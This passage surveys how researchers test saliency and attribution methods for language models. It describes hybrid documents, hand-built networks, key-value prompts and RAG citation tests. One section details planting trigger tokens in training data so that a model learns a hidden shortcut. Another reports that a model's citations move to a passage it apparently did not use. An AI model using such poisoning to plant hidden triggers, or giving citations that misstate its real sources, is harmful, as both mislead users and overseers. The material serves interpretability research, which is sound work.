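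Poerner and colleagues applied the same idea to text with what they call hybrid documents. They trained classifiers on two collections. One was 20 Newsgroups, which has posts on 20 topics, and the other was a set of favourable and unfavourable customer reviews from the website Yelp. They then cut the test documents into sentences, shuffled these, joined them ten at a time, and had the classifiers label the results. Each word keeps the label of the document it came from. If $t^*$ is the highest-scored word, $y(t^*)$ the label of its original document, and $f(X)$ the label that the classifier gives to the hybrid document $X$, then

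$$\text{hit} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y(t^*) = f(X) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One classifier assigned a hybrid document to the newsgroup on Middle East politics. The document included a sentence from that group, "The Armenians just shot and shot". The map based on the length of the gradient wrongly peaked on "denominational", a word from another post, while the LIMSSE map peaked inside the right fragment.

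Unlike earlier tests that erase words, this design keeps the sentences grammatical. It also removes the problem of the surname "Kolstad", because any word from an electronics post counts as evidence for electronics, whether or not a person would have marked it.

The test still assumes that sentences usually support the label of the document they came from. Poerner and colleagues point out that a favourable review may contain complaints and will almost certainly contain neutral sentences. If a classifier calls a hybrid document unfavourable because of a complaint from a favourable review, a saliency map that correctly highlights the complaint will be scored as a miss. Poerner and colleagues also discarded hybrid documents whose predicted label matched none of the ten sentences, which removed under 0.1 percent of the Yelp documents but 14 to 20 percent of the newsgroup ones.

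### Different winners in the same paper

Poerner and colleagues scored the same methods on hybrid documents, on the human word lists for newsgroup posts, and on verb agreement. The table shows the range of each method's scores, in percent, across four types of recurrent network (GRU, LSTM and their quasi-recurrent versions).

| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Human word lists | Subject rule |
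|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 93–94 | 83–87 | 76–85 | 62–67 |
| LRP | 84–92 | 79–85 | 72–85 | 86–91 |
| DeepLIFT | 85–94 | 78–84 | 70–84 | 85–91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 84–90 | 60–81 | 21–82 | 78–90 |
| Erasure, one word at a time | 71–84 | 60–78 | 10–77 | 85–91 |
| Erasure, seven words at a time | 77–93 | 62–78 | 35–74 | 63–65 |
| Gradient times input | 77–88 | 59–79 | 14–80 | 56–81 |
| Gradient length | 61–70 | 25–47 | 7–31 | 19–63 |
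| Always the last word | – | – | – | 66–67 |
| Random word | 67–70 | 19–22 | 6–9 | 27 |

The random scores differ so much because Yelp has only two labels, and a classifier usually predicts the label that most of the text has. A score of 70 percent is therefore worthless on Yelp but would be respectable on the newsgroups.

A version of LIMSSE scores highest in eight of the ten comparisons on hybrid documents, counting those with a convolutional network. On the subject rule, however, LIMSSE does no better than always choosing the last word. The stretches of text it uses are long enough to find "outstanding" in a review, but too short to connect a verb with a distant subject.

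The two erasure rows show a similar reversal from changing a single setting. A review may contain "great", "delicious" and "friendly", and if one is erased, the others still support the prediction. Erasing seven words at a time removes more of the evidence and usually works better on Yelp. But each word's score is then an average over all the seven-word stretches that contain it, so words near a subject also score highly, and one of them often scores highest.

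The choice between explaining the raw score and explaining the probability affects results differently in the two collections. For the convolutional network, gradient times input scored 86 percent with the raw score and 95 percent with the probability on Yelp, but 89 and 81 percent on the newsgroups. Poerner and colleagues suggest that a network with only two labels has little reason to keep evidence for one label separate from evidence against the other, so some of the information shows up only in the probability.

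They recommend LIMSSE, LRP and DeepLIFT for tasks that depend on short, self-contained clues, but only LRP and DeepLIFT for tasks that depend on distant words. A next-word prediction can depend on both, as "vote" did on "polling station" and on "people", so neither recommendation applies directly to language models. A method that does well on both kinds of task is the safer choice.

### Planting a shortcut in the training data

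Poerner and colleagues had to assume that their classifiers relied on sentences with the predicted label. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) instead changed the training data so that a classifier would learn to rely on tokens they chose. They call this kind of clue a shortcut, and real data contain many. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review when it includes a rating such as "3 out of 10", which a developer would want a saliency method to reveal.

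The procedure has six steps:

1. **Choose a type of shortcut.** In the single-token type, the invented token "#0" gives a text the label 0 and "#1" gives it the label 1. In the token-in-context type, "#0" and "#1" have this effect only if another special token is also present. In the ordered-pair type, both tokens occur and the label depends on which comes first.
2. **Add synthetic examples.** Take real texts at random, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions, and set the label that the shortcut prescribes. This enlarges the data by 20 percent. For the two-token types, also insert one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that it means nothing by itself.
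3. **Train two models** of the same design, one on the original data and one on the mixed data. They should do about equally well on ordinary test texts.
4. **Check that the model uses the shortcut.** On a test set in which every text contains the shortcut, the model trained on mixed data should be almost always right and the other should be at chance.
5. **Compute saliency maps** for the model trained on mixed data.
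6. **Compare the highest-scored tokens with the planted ones.**

Bastings and colleagues applied this to short film reviews of about 20 tokens (SST2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used an LSTM and BERT. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7 percent on the synthetic test sets, compared with 50 percent for models trained on the original data. Learning the shortcut lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points.

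The two accuracy checks make this a test of faithfulness. The 50 percent result shows that nothing else in the synthetic texts predicts their labels, so a model that is nearly always right must be using the planted tokens. Ordinary words could still contribute when they happen to agree with the shortcut, so Bastings and colleagues also ran a version in which the shortcut always contradicted the text's original label, and the results were very similar. The test also clearly separates faithfulness from plausibility, since no reader would expect "#0" to make a film review favourable.

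They score the maps in two ways. If $k$ is the number of planted tokens, $G(x)$ the planted tokens in text $x$, and $D$ the set of test texts, precision at $k$ is

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}$$

The other measure, mean rank, is how far down the list of tokens one has to go, on average, to find all the planted ones. If a map ranks two planted tokens first and thirteenth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 13. A perfect method has a precision of 1 and a mean rank equal to $k$.

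The table gives the precision on the IMDB reviews, with the mean rank in parentheses.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 (1) | 0.50 (22) | 0.52 (50) | 0.99 (1) | 0.87 (2) | 0.96 (2) |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 (1) | 0.35 (212) | 0.81 (24) | 0.59 (106) | 0.35 (214) | 0.50 (189) |
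| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 (1) | 0.67 (118) | 0.79 (95) | 0.59 (105) | 0.35 (213) | 0.50 (190) |
| Integrated Gradients, special-token baseline | 1.00 (1) | 0.71 (113) | 0.81 (89) | 0.99 (1) | 0.64 (109) | 0.61 (83) |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 (1) | 0.66 (82) | 0.80 (40) | 0.99 (2) | 0.77 (97) | 0.71 (56) |
| Random | 0.00 (120) | 0.01 (161) | 0.01 (162) | – | – | – |

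(Integrated Gradients used 1,000 steps, except for BERT with the zero baseline, where 100 and 1,000 gave the same figures. The special token stands for an unknown word in the LSTM and for a masked word in BERT.)

For BERT, the length of the gradient finds the planted tokens almost perfectly, with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Even where precision is 0.87, the mean rank is 2, so a missing token is usually just below the top two. For the LSTM, the gradient's length reliably finds only one of the two planted tokens. Gradient times input works better for the LSTM, where it finds every single-token shortcut. For BERT on the same task, it ranks the shortcut token 106th on average, hardly better than the random ranking of the LSTM's inputs.

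A method that scores perfectly on the easiest shortcut can also do badly on others. When the LSTM's shortcut needs a second token, the precision of gradient times input falls from 1.00 to 0.35, and the method's mean rank of 212 is worse than random. This may be because the method often gives one of the two tokens a negative score, which puts that token at the bottom of the ranking.

The precision of Integrated Gradients depends heavily on the baseline. For the single-token shortcut in BERT, it is 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with a zero vector, and 0.28 with the token that BERT uses to pad short texts. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 makes little difference. Taking the mean of the gradient's entries instead of the gradient's length reduces the precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46.

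Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple shortcuts in BERT. Yet it was the worst method in most of Poerner and colleagues' tests, and Ding and Koehn rejected it for agreement because it is never negative. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests have different requirements. In an agreement test, a map must separate evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. In a shortcut test, all the planted tokens are expected to be evidence, so a method only needs to find where the model is sensitive. The results also depend on the model, as they did in the agreement test on BERT and Llama 3.2.

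The two-token results are harder to interpret than the single-token ones. If a label depends on "#0" and a context token together, neither has any effect alone. This is much like the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, for which three defensible methods divided the credit in three different ways. A map that gives all the credit to one token loses half a point, even though it may be following its own definition correctly. Low ranks are stronger evidence against a method, because no sensible division of credit would put a decisive token below a hundred irrelevant ones. Each result also comes from a single trained model, so small differences may be due to chance.

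### Pasted objects and questions about a scene

Image researchers had already arranged training data in a similar way. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe BAM, a 2019 collection made by pasting objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Every picture has an object label and a scene label, and the experimenters train one network on each kind of label. The dog should receive more weight in the object network's map than in the scene network's. A method that merely highlights prominent objects fails this test because it produces the same map for both networks. It could still do well when judged against a human-drawn box around the dog, since the box would be the same for both. BAM tests only relative faithfulness, because the experimenters know which map should give the dog more weight but not how much more.

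In CLEVR-XAI, a network answers questions about artificial scenes of simple three-dimensional shapes. The experimenters choose questions whose relevant objects they know. Changing the question then changes the expected evidence while the picture stays the same. The experimenters assume that the network answers by looking at those objects, so the design tests faithfulness only to the extent that high accuracy rules out other strategies.

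### Networks whose workings are known

Instead of the data, an experimenter can simplify the network's task until its answer has only one reasonable explanation. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained tiny LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers. The input is a sequence of pairs. In two of them the first entry holds a number, $n_a$ or $n_b$, and the second is zero. In the rest the first entry is zero and the second holds an irrelevant number. Since the output is $n_a + n_b$ or $n_a - n_b$, the scores should be

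$$R_a = n_a, \qquad R_b = n_b \ \text{ or } \ {-n_b}$$

and zero everywhere else. The researchers trained 50 networks for each task until their errors were negligible.

Gradient times input, erasure, one version of LRP and contextual decomposition were all nearly perfect on addition. Contextual decomposition splits an LSTM's computation into the contribution of a chosen word and that of everything else. The methods' results differed on subtraction, which requires the network to remember which number came first.

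| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of scores on the two numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | −1 | 100 |
| LRP, no credit to gates | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99 |
| Gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98 |
| Erasure | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49 |
| LRP, credit split in proportion | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15 |

The two versions of LRP differ only in how they treat gates, the parts of an LSTM that multiply a signal to let it through or block it. One assigns all the credit to the signal, and the other divides the credit between the gate and the signal in proportion to their values. The test sequences have 13 or 14 positions, so a share of 15 percent on the two numbers is about what a uniform map would give.

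Arras and colleagues suspect that erasure failed because the networks had always seen two relevant numbers in training and became unreliable when one was missing. If so, erasure correctly measured how the networks responded to inputs unlike those in training. So even when researchers place the evidence themselves, they know what the network computes only for inputs like those it was trained on.

The researchers describe their test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on harder problems. A follow-up, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), found that the successful version of LRP does worse when the LSTM has more memory cells, possibly because the larger network also stores the numbers in its gates. A perfect score on a network with one memory cell is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a language model.

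An experimenter can go further and set the network's weights by hand. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) built four such networks, which solve small puzzles about strings of letters or brackets without error. In one puzzle, the network has to decide whether a string contains "a" followed later by "b", or one of three similar pairs. The answer for "aacb" is yes because of both a's and the b, so these letters should have non-zero scores and the c should have zero.

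Hao solved this puzzle with two networks. One keeps counters, including one that increases when a "b" arrives after an "a". The other simulates an automaton and stores only the current state and the latest letter, overwriting both at every step. The two networks give the same answer for every string, but their saliency maps differ greatly. Most methods highlight at least some of the right letters for the counter network, but for the automaton network, the plain gradient, gradient times input and LRP give a non-zero score only to the last letter when used to explain the network's answer.

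Hao also repeatedly removed the highest-scored letter until none of the four pairs remained in the string. The table shows how much of the string was removed on average, so lower is better. Every shortened string is still a valid input to these networks, so the usual objection that erasure creates invalid inputs doesn't apply.

| Method | Counters (%) | Automaton (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
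| Integrated Gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Erasure | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Integrated Gradients performs nearly as well as possible on one network and close to chance on the other. Hao observes that nobody knows in advance which of the two networks a trained model resembles.

Knowing exactly how a network works does not always settle what its saliency map should look like. In the counter network, LRP gives no credit to the "a" that begins a pair. Hao treats this as a failure, since the pair would not exist without the "a". But Hao also explains that the "a" does not itself increase the counter that determines the answer, and the LRP map reflects this. Erasure has a different problem with the automaton. It replaces a letter with a row of zeros, which makes this network restart from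 its initial state, so the scores describe the effect of a restart rather than of a missing letter.

Some failures may also come from building networks by hand. Hao used extreme weights that keep gates almost exactly open or closed, which makes gradients vanish. On a puzzle about whether a string has more a's than b's, LRP gives every letter a score of zero when the counts are equal. These all-zero maps appeared for 42.1 percent of test strings at one gate setting, but for 6.5 percent at a less extreme one, where the network still solved the puzzle 99.8 percent of the time. A method that fails on hand-set weights may therefore do better on trained ones.

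The equivalent for transformers is Tracr, a 2023 compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. InterpBench, from 2024, instead trains transformers to carry out given programs in a prescribed way, so their weights look more like those of ordinary models. Researchers have used these models mainly to test methods that search for a network's internal mechanisms, but could also use them to score saliency maps.

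These designs come closest to a pure test of faithfulness, but the experimenter still has to decide how an explanation should divide credit among the parts of the input. Suppose a compiled program computes what share of the letters in a string are "x". For "xax" the answer is 2/3. Deleting an "x" lowers it to 1/2, and deleting the "a" raises it to 1. The "a" therefore has the larger effect, even though the program counts occurrences of "x".

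### Does success carry over to natural predictions?

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, object that planting a token establishes the correct rank of only that token. In a 200-word review that includes one "#0", the correct rank of "#0" is known, but the correct order of the other 199 words is not. Most natural predictions have no "#0" and rest on many weak clues, so users want to know the order of the ordinary words. Jukić and colleagues recommend combining such tests with other kinds of evidence, since each has its own weakness.

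Bastings and colleagues respond to the related concern that results on artificial problems may not hold for real data. They argue that mixing real and synthetic examples narrows the gap, because the model has to learn the complex patterns of real reviews as well as the simple shortcut. This is an advantage over a network that can only subtract two numbers. Their BERT classifiers have 109 million parameters and still judge ordinary reviews about as well as before. The researchers also made their shortcuts involve context and order because real giveaways such as "3 out of 10" have both.

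The reply makes the model more realistic, but the evidence is still artificial because every test text contains a token that never occurs in ordinary language and makes the label nearly certain. The results also vary with the setup. The best method differs between BERT and the LSTM, and scores fall when a shortcut needs a second token. The rankings are therefore unlikely to hold for predictions that involve no shortcut.

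We learn more when a method fails on planted evidence than when it succeeds. If a method ranks the one decisive token 106th, we have little reason to trust it with subtler evidence. If it passes, we learn that it can find a strong, isolated clue in that kind of model, which is useful to a developer who suspects such a clue.

Constructed evidence has not led researchers to agree on a best method for images either. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reviewed sixteen designs, which together tested 32 explanation methods, and found that different methods came first in different designs. They attribute this to differences in models, datasets and design. The only consistent result they found was that certain methods never came first. Eleven of the sixteen designs also depend on a fixed set of images, so users cannot easily repeat the test on their own data.

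### Constructed evidence for language models

Most of the text tests above use classifiers with a few labels. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adapts joined inputs to models that generate text. It joins two segments, asks a question whose answer is in the second, and explains the model's prediction of the first token of that answer. The score rises with the weight a map puts on the relevant words of the second segment and falls with the weight it puts on the first segment.

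Only part of this expected evidence comes from how the input was constructed. Two other language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, marked which words of the second segment are necessary for the answer. Checking whether a saliency method avoids the first segment tests faithfulness in the same sense as with hybrid documents, provided that the model being explained ignores that segment. Checking whether the method highlights the marked words is closer to a test of plausibility, with language models in place of human judges.

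*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) plants the evidence in the training data instead, as Bastings and colleagues did, but for a different purpose. Its benchmark, CATT, uses language models fine-tuned on documents about invented facts. When a model later states one of these facts, the researchers know it learned the fact from those documents, and the methods under test have to find the right document. These methods attribute a prediction to training documents rather than to words in the prompt, so they are not saliency methods in the usual sense.

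One result is nonetheless relevant to saliency maps. The methods score each token of a training document, then combine these scores into one for the whole document. The researchers found that the evidence sits in a small part of the document and that the usual averaging over all tokens obscures it with noise. Using only the highest token scores raised the share of true sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points. By changing one property of the documents at a time, they also found that repeating a fact in several documents, or adding documents with similar wording, made the sources harder to find.

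The experimenter can place a fact among many others in the prompt and check whether the saliency map highlights it. *TokenShapley* (2025) reports a perfect score for its own method on a test of this kind.

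## Prompts in which the answer's source passage is known

People often ask a language model to answer a question from a text they supply, such as a contract or a web page. These prompts are the closest equivalent to a photograph with a box around the dog. The answer usually appears in the supplied text, which is rarely true of an ordinary next word, so researchers can treat the sentence or phrase that contains it as the expected evidence.

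Some researchers write the text themselves, such as a list of random keys and values or a long document with one fact inserted. Others reuse datasets in which people marked the part of a Wikipedia page that answers a question, or labelled the key phrases of an answer with the passage they came from.

### A key-value prompt, step by step

An invented prompt contains the list "k7: 4182, m3: 9056, r9: 2773" and the question "What is the value of m3?" The model answers "9056". The values are random, so the model cannot have learned this answer in training, and "9056" occurs only once in the prompt.

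Three parts of the prompt must matter: the number "9056", the "m3" beside it and the "m3" in the question. Without the number there is nothing to copy, and without either "m3" there is no way to tell which number to copy. Four edits check whether a particular model works this way:

- Change 9056 to 6310. The answer should become 6310.
- Ask for the value of r9 instead. The answer should become 2773.
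- Swap the keys m3 and r9 in the list, leaving the numbers in place. The answer should again become 2773.
- Change 4182 to 5500. The answer should stay the same.

As with the two-token shortcuts, knowing that all three parts are needed does not determine how to divide the credit among them. Tests usually avoid this problem by scoring whole pairs, so a map passes if "m3: 9056" ranks first. This scoring leaves out the "m3" in the question, although the answer depends on it just as much.

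If the list contains the fact "m3: 9056" twice, deleting either copy alone leaves the answer unchanged, so erasure gives both a score of zero. The Shapley-Shubik method gives each a score of one half. To find out which copy the model uses, an experimenter can change one to 6310 and see which number the model outputs, though the contradiction may itself alter the model's behavior.

### TokenShapley and its rivals

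*TokenShapley* uses 500 such lists of about 5,000 tokens each. For each token in the supplied text, its method stores an embedding of the preceding words. To explain an answer token, it finds the ten entries whose preceding words most resemble the text before that token, and calculates how much each entry would help a nearest-neighbour rule predict that token.

The main rival, ContextCite, removes random sets of sentences from the text, records how the model's output changes, and fits a linear formula to the results:

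$$\text{output} \approx b + \sum_i w_i m_i$$

$m_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was kept and 0 if it was removed, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. Two simpler methods measure similarity, one between the model's internal representations of tokens and the other between OpenAI's embeddings of the answer and of each passage. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method found the right source. Methods that need a language model used Llama-3-8B.

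| Method | Key-value lists | QuoteSum | Verifiability-Granular |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenShapley | 100 | 92.5 | 82.2 |
| ContextCite, 64 random removals | 100 | – | – |
| ContextCite, 8 random removals | 82.8 | – | – |
| Internal similarity | 91.0 | 83.9 | 70.8 |
| Embedding similarity | 57.8 | 53.4 | 70.1 |

The perfect score on the lists is weak evidence for the method, because a program that searches for an exact match also gets 100 percent, as *TokenShapley* acknowledges. The method is itself partly a search for matches, because its formula can give a positive score only to tokens identical to the answer token being explained. In the invented list, it could credit "9056" but not either occurrence of "m3". The lists are more useful for exposing weak methods, such as embedding similarity.

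QuoteSum (1,319 examples) and Verifiability-Granular (197) contain questions, passages and answers. People marked key words in the answers and recorded which passage each came from. Since the datasets supply the answers, the labels show where an answer's words can be found, not what led Llama-3 to predict them.

The two leading methods are almost tied on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, where the expected evidence is the answer marked on a Wikipedia page. With five sentences selected, TokenShapley has an F1 of 0.417, and ContextCite with 256 removals has 0.412.

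The ranking changes when the test measures an effect on the model. For summaries of news articles, removing the sentences that TokenShapley scored highest lowered the log probability of Llama-3's summary by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 removals. This test favours ContextCite, which fits its weights to the effects of removing sentences, but it also measures how much the sentences affect the model's output, which QuoteSum's labels cannot.

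### Support and cause

Researchers use "attribution" both for finding a passage that supports an answer and for finding the passage that caused the model to give it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates the difference with the answer "The capital of Germany is Berlin". Citing a document that merely mentions Berlin would be incorrect, because it doesn't support the answer. Citing a document that states the fact is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from that document. If the model generated the answer from its training and then selected a document that matched, the citation is unfaithful.

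A reader can check whether a cited passage supports a claim by reading the passage. This is often enough, for example for a lawyer who wants to verify a claim about a contract and does not care how the model found it. But someone investigating an attack needs to know which text caused the output. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides an instruction in a document, and the instruction can determine the output without supporting any claim in it. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces outputs back to texts in long prompts, lists investigating such attacks among its uses.

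One can test whether the passage caused the answer by removing the passage and asking again. If the answer disappears, the model needed the passage. If the answer stays, the model may have used memory or another copy of the fact both times, or it may have used the passage the first time and memory only after the passage was removed.

Altering the passage helps to show whether the model took the answer from it or recalled it from training. If the passage is changed to give Bonn as Germany's capital and the model answers "Bonn", it must have used the passage. If it still answers "Berlin", it may have ignored the passage or rejected the claim as implausible. Key-value lists of invented names and random numbers avoid this ambiguity, which is their main advantage over questions about the real world.

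*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines a model's internal values because the model can write the same text whether the answer came from a document or from memory. The paper uses activation patching, which replaces internal values with those from another run, to find the components that influence a citation.

### When the model already knows the answer

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page that says programmers can use `df.append()` in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. The page supports the model's answer, but removing it may change nothing if the model learned the same fact in training. A removal-based method then scores the page near zero, as if it were irrelevant.

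They therefore measure whether the answers are right. With $\text{Acc}$ for the model's accuracy on a set of questions, they ask what share of the text's benefit the top-scored passages provide alone, and what share is lost without them:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no text}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full text}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no text}}} \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full text}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without top}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full text}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no text}}}$$

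Suppose a model answers 40 percent of questions correctly with no text and 80 percent with the full text. It gets 70 percent with only the top passage and 75 percent with everything except that passage. Sufficiency is 0.75 but necessity is 0.125, as one would expect if other passages repeat the fact.

With Llama 3 8B, TokenShapley's top passage had a sufficiency of 0.46 and a necessity of 0.06. So although TokenShapley found every source in the key-value lists, here it tended to pick passages that the model could do without. TracLLM's top passage had a necessity of 0.75. These figures seem noisy, however, because the necessity of TracLLM's top three passages together was only 0.38, lower than that of the first alone.

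Trinh and colleagues also compare each method's ranking of passages before and after they train the model further on texts that overlap with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the four methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43 with Llama 3 8B. Trinh and colleagues regard these low scores as a failure, because a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned the fact. Their reasoning holds if the methods are meant to measure how well a passage supports the answer. But if they are meant to measure how much a passage caused the answer, the passage should lose credit once the model no longer depends on it, and the ranking should change.

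A further test used 1,987 cybersecurity prompts, each combining three passages from the texts used in the model's extra training with three from texts left out of it. The four methods were adapted to label each passage as learned or new, but none could do this reliably. A low score could therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

### A citation that moves when four words do

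Models that answer from retrieved documents often write their own attributions in the form of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, refined an earlier test of whether such citations can be trusted. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024, a question and five passages, and had it cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage that sentence hadn't cited, and ran the model again.

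In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, leaving the article about Ledger in the prompt. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of sentences on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on one based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had developed from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. These models' citations moved about as often or slightly more, although the study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more.

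Such tests need a comparison without the added words, because a high citation rate can be misleading on its own. In one version, Khan and Bhuyan added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The new answers cited that passage somewhere in the answer 79 to 90 percent of the time, but the rate without the added words was 100 percent.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that the model often cites a source it did not use. The experiment more directly shows that copying words into a passage can lead the model to cite it. The altered cartoon summary contains part of the answer, so the model may have used it in the second run, and the original citation of the Ledger article may still have been faithful. Removing that article, or changing the actor's name in it, would test this.

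### Evidence spread over many words

A saliency method should be expected to highlight a marked answer span only if the answer depends on one place in the text. This is roughly true of prompts from SQuAD, which has questions about short paragraphs, but not of prompts from IMDb film reviews, where many words can express the same opinion. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of prompt in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*.

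Their own method, LTP, starts with the output vector for the predicted token and passes it backwards through the model. It follows both the information the layers carry and the attention weights and gates that control where that information goes.

The evaluation scored the maps by zeroing token embeddings, not by comparing the maps with the marked spans. It replaced the embeddings of the top-scored tokens with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token, which should fall. It then did the same to all the other tokens, in which case the probability should stay high. The overall score is the difference between the two measures. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, summarised over different numbers of tokens.

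| Method | SQuAD, top tokens removed | SQuAD, only top tokens kept | Difference | IMDb, top tokens removed | IMDb, only top tokens kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 17.7 | 92.5 | 74.8 | 69.3 | 99.5 | 30.2 |
| Attention, all layers | 17.1 | 89.5 | 72.4 | 79.9 | 91.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 17.9 | 79.5 | 61.6 | 81.3 | 92.4 | 11.1 |
| Attention, last layer | 22.0 | 82.0 | 60.1 | 79.7 | 91.6 | 11.9 |
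| DePass | 19.3 | 78.5 | 59.2 | 85.5 | 69.7 | −15.8 |
| Gradient times input | 34.1 | 63.2 | 29.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 | 1.7 |
| Random | 50.6 | 52.4 | 1.8 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 1.5 |

On SQuAD, averaged attention scores nearly as high as LTP, and three more methods score about 60. On the reviews, no method other than LTP scores above 12, and DePass, which splits the model's computation into contributions from each token, does worse than random.

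Part of this decline comes from the task. Removing random words from a review hardly affects the prediction, so a good map stands out less. LTP's score falls by more than half, but its lead still shows that better maps were possible, and that doing well on answer spans does not mean doing well on scattered evidence. Jantsch and colleagues concede that the usual objection to erasure also applies to their zeroed embeddings.

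Evidence can also affect an answer indirectly. Suppose a prompt says that Sam has three apples and buys four more, and the model writes "3 + 4 = 7" and then "The answer is 7". The last sentence may depend almost entirely on the calculation, so a map of its direct influences would highlight little of the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add the influence that passes through earlier generated text. If $d_i$ is the direct share of prompt sentence $i$ in the answer, $g$ the share of the calculation, and $c_i$ the share of sentence $i$ in the calculation, then

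$$\text{total}_i = d_i + g\,c_i$$

In an invented example, "Sam has three apples" has a direct share of 0.1 and the calculation has a share of 0.9. The calculation depends equally on both prompt sentences, so each gains 0.45, which brings their totals to 0.55 and 0.45. The direct shares alone would be 0.1 and 0.

One test used school mathematics questions with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the original sentences. An original sentence counts as covered if its share of the map is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. When sentences in Llama 3 8B were scored by erasing them, adding the indirect influence raised average coverage from 0.26 to 0.44. With Integrated Gradients, adding it lowered coverage slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151.

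The expected evidence rests on the strong assumption that the model relied on every original sentence equally, when we know only that the inserted sentences are useless. A faithful saliency map would lose points if one number mattered more than another or if an original sentence only gave background.

### Models whose weights are closed

Gradients, attention weights and patching require access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Google do not provide for their leading models. Outsiders can still change a prompt and compare the outputs.

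If they can also see token probabilities, they can use the method from Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*. Instead of deleting a token, it averages over everything that could have stood in its place, weighted by how likely each replacement $v$ is given the rest of the prompt:

$$\text{score}_t = \ln \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_v P(v \mid \text{rest of prompt})\; P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with } v)}$$

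In "The capital of Japan is", the likely replacements for "Japan" are other countries. If "Tokyo" has a probability of 0.9 with "Japan" and 0.03 on average with the replacements, the score is ln 30, or about 3.4. Averaging over replacements avoids the unnatural gaps that deletion leaves, but it requires probabilities that many commercial services do not return.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) use only text. They collect 20,000 outputs from the closed model and train a small network to tell real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones. A second network, ESCI, learns from the first to pick the prompt sentences that go best with a given output sentence. A text-only version of LIME makes about 1,000 new queries per prompt, so ESCI needs fewer queries in total after about 20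 prompts. ESCI's scores reflect which sentences tend to go together in the model's outputs, and Rezaee and colleagues do not claim that the scores establish causes.

### Other language models as judges

To evaluate ESCI on free-form responses, which have no marked answer span, Rezaee and colleagues prompted five language models to score the importance of each prompt sentence and measured how well ESCI agreed with the scores. They argue that human annotations often reflect people's own ways of thinking, whereas large language models share "inductive biases" with the model being explained because they all generate text one token at a time.

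This argument is weaker because the judges generate their scores in response to a prompt, much as a person might guess which sentences mattered, and the scores aren't taken from the judges' internal computation. All the judges were trained on human writing, so their scores probably reflect many of the same human expectations. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, but no similar formula corrects for agreement that comes from these shared expectations.

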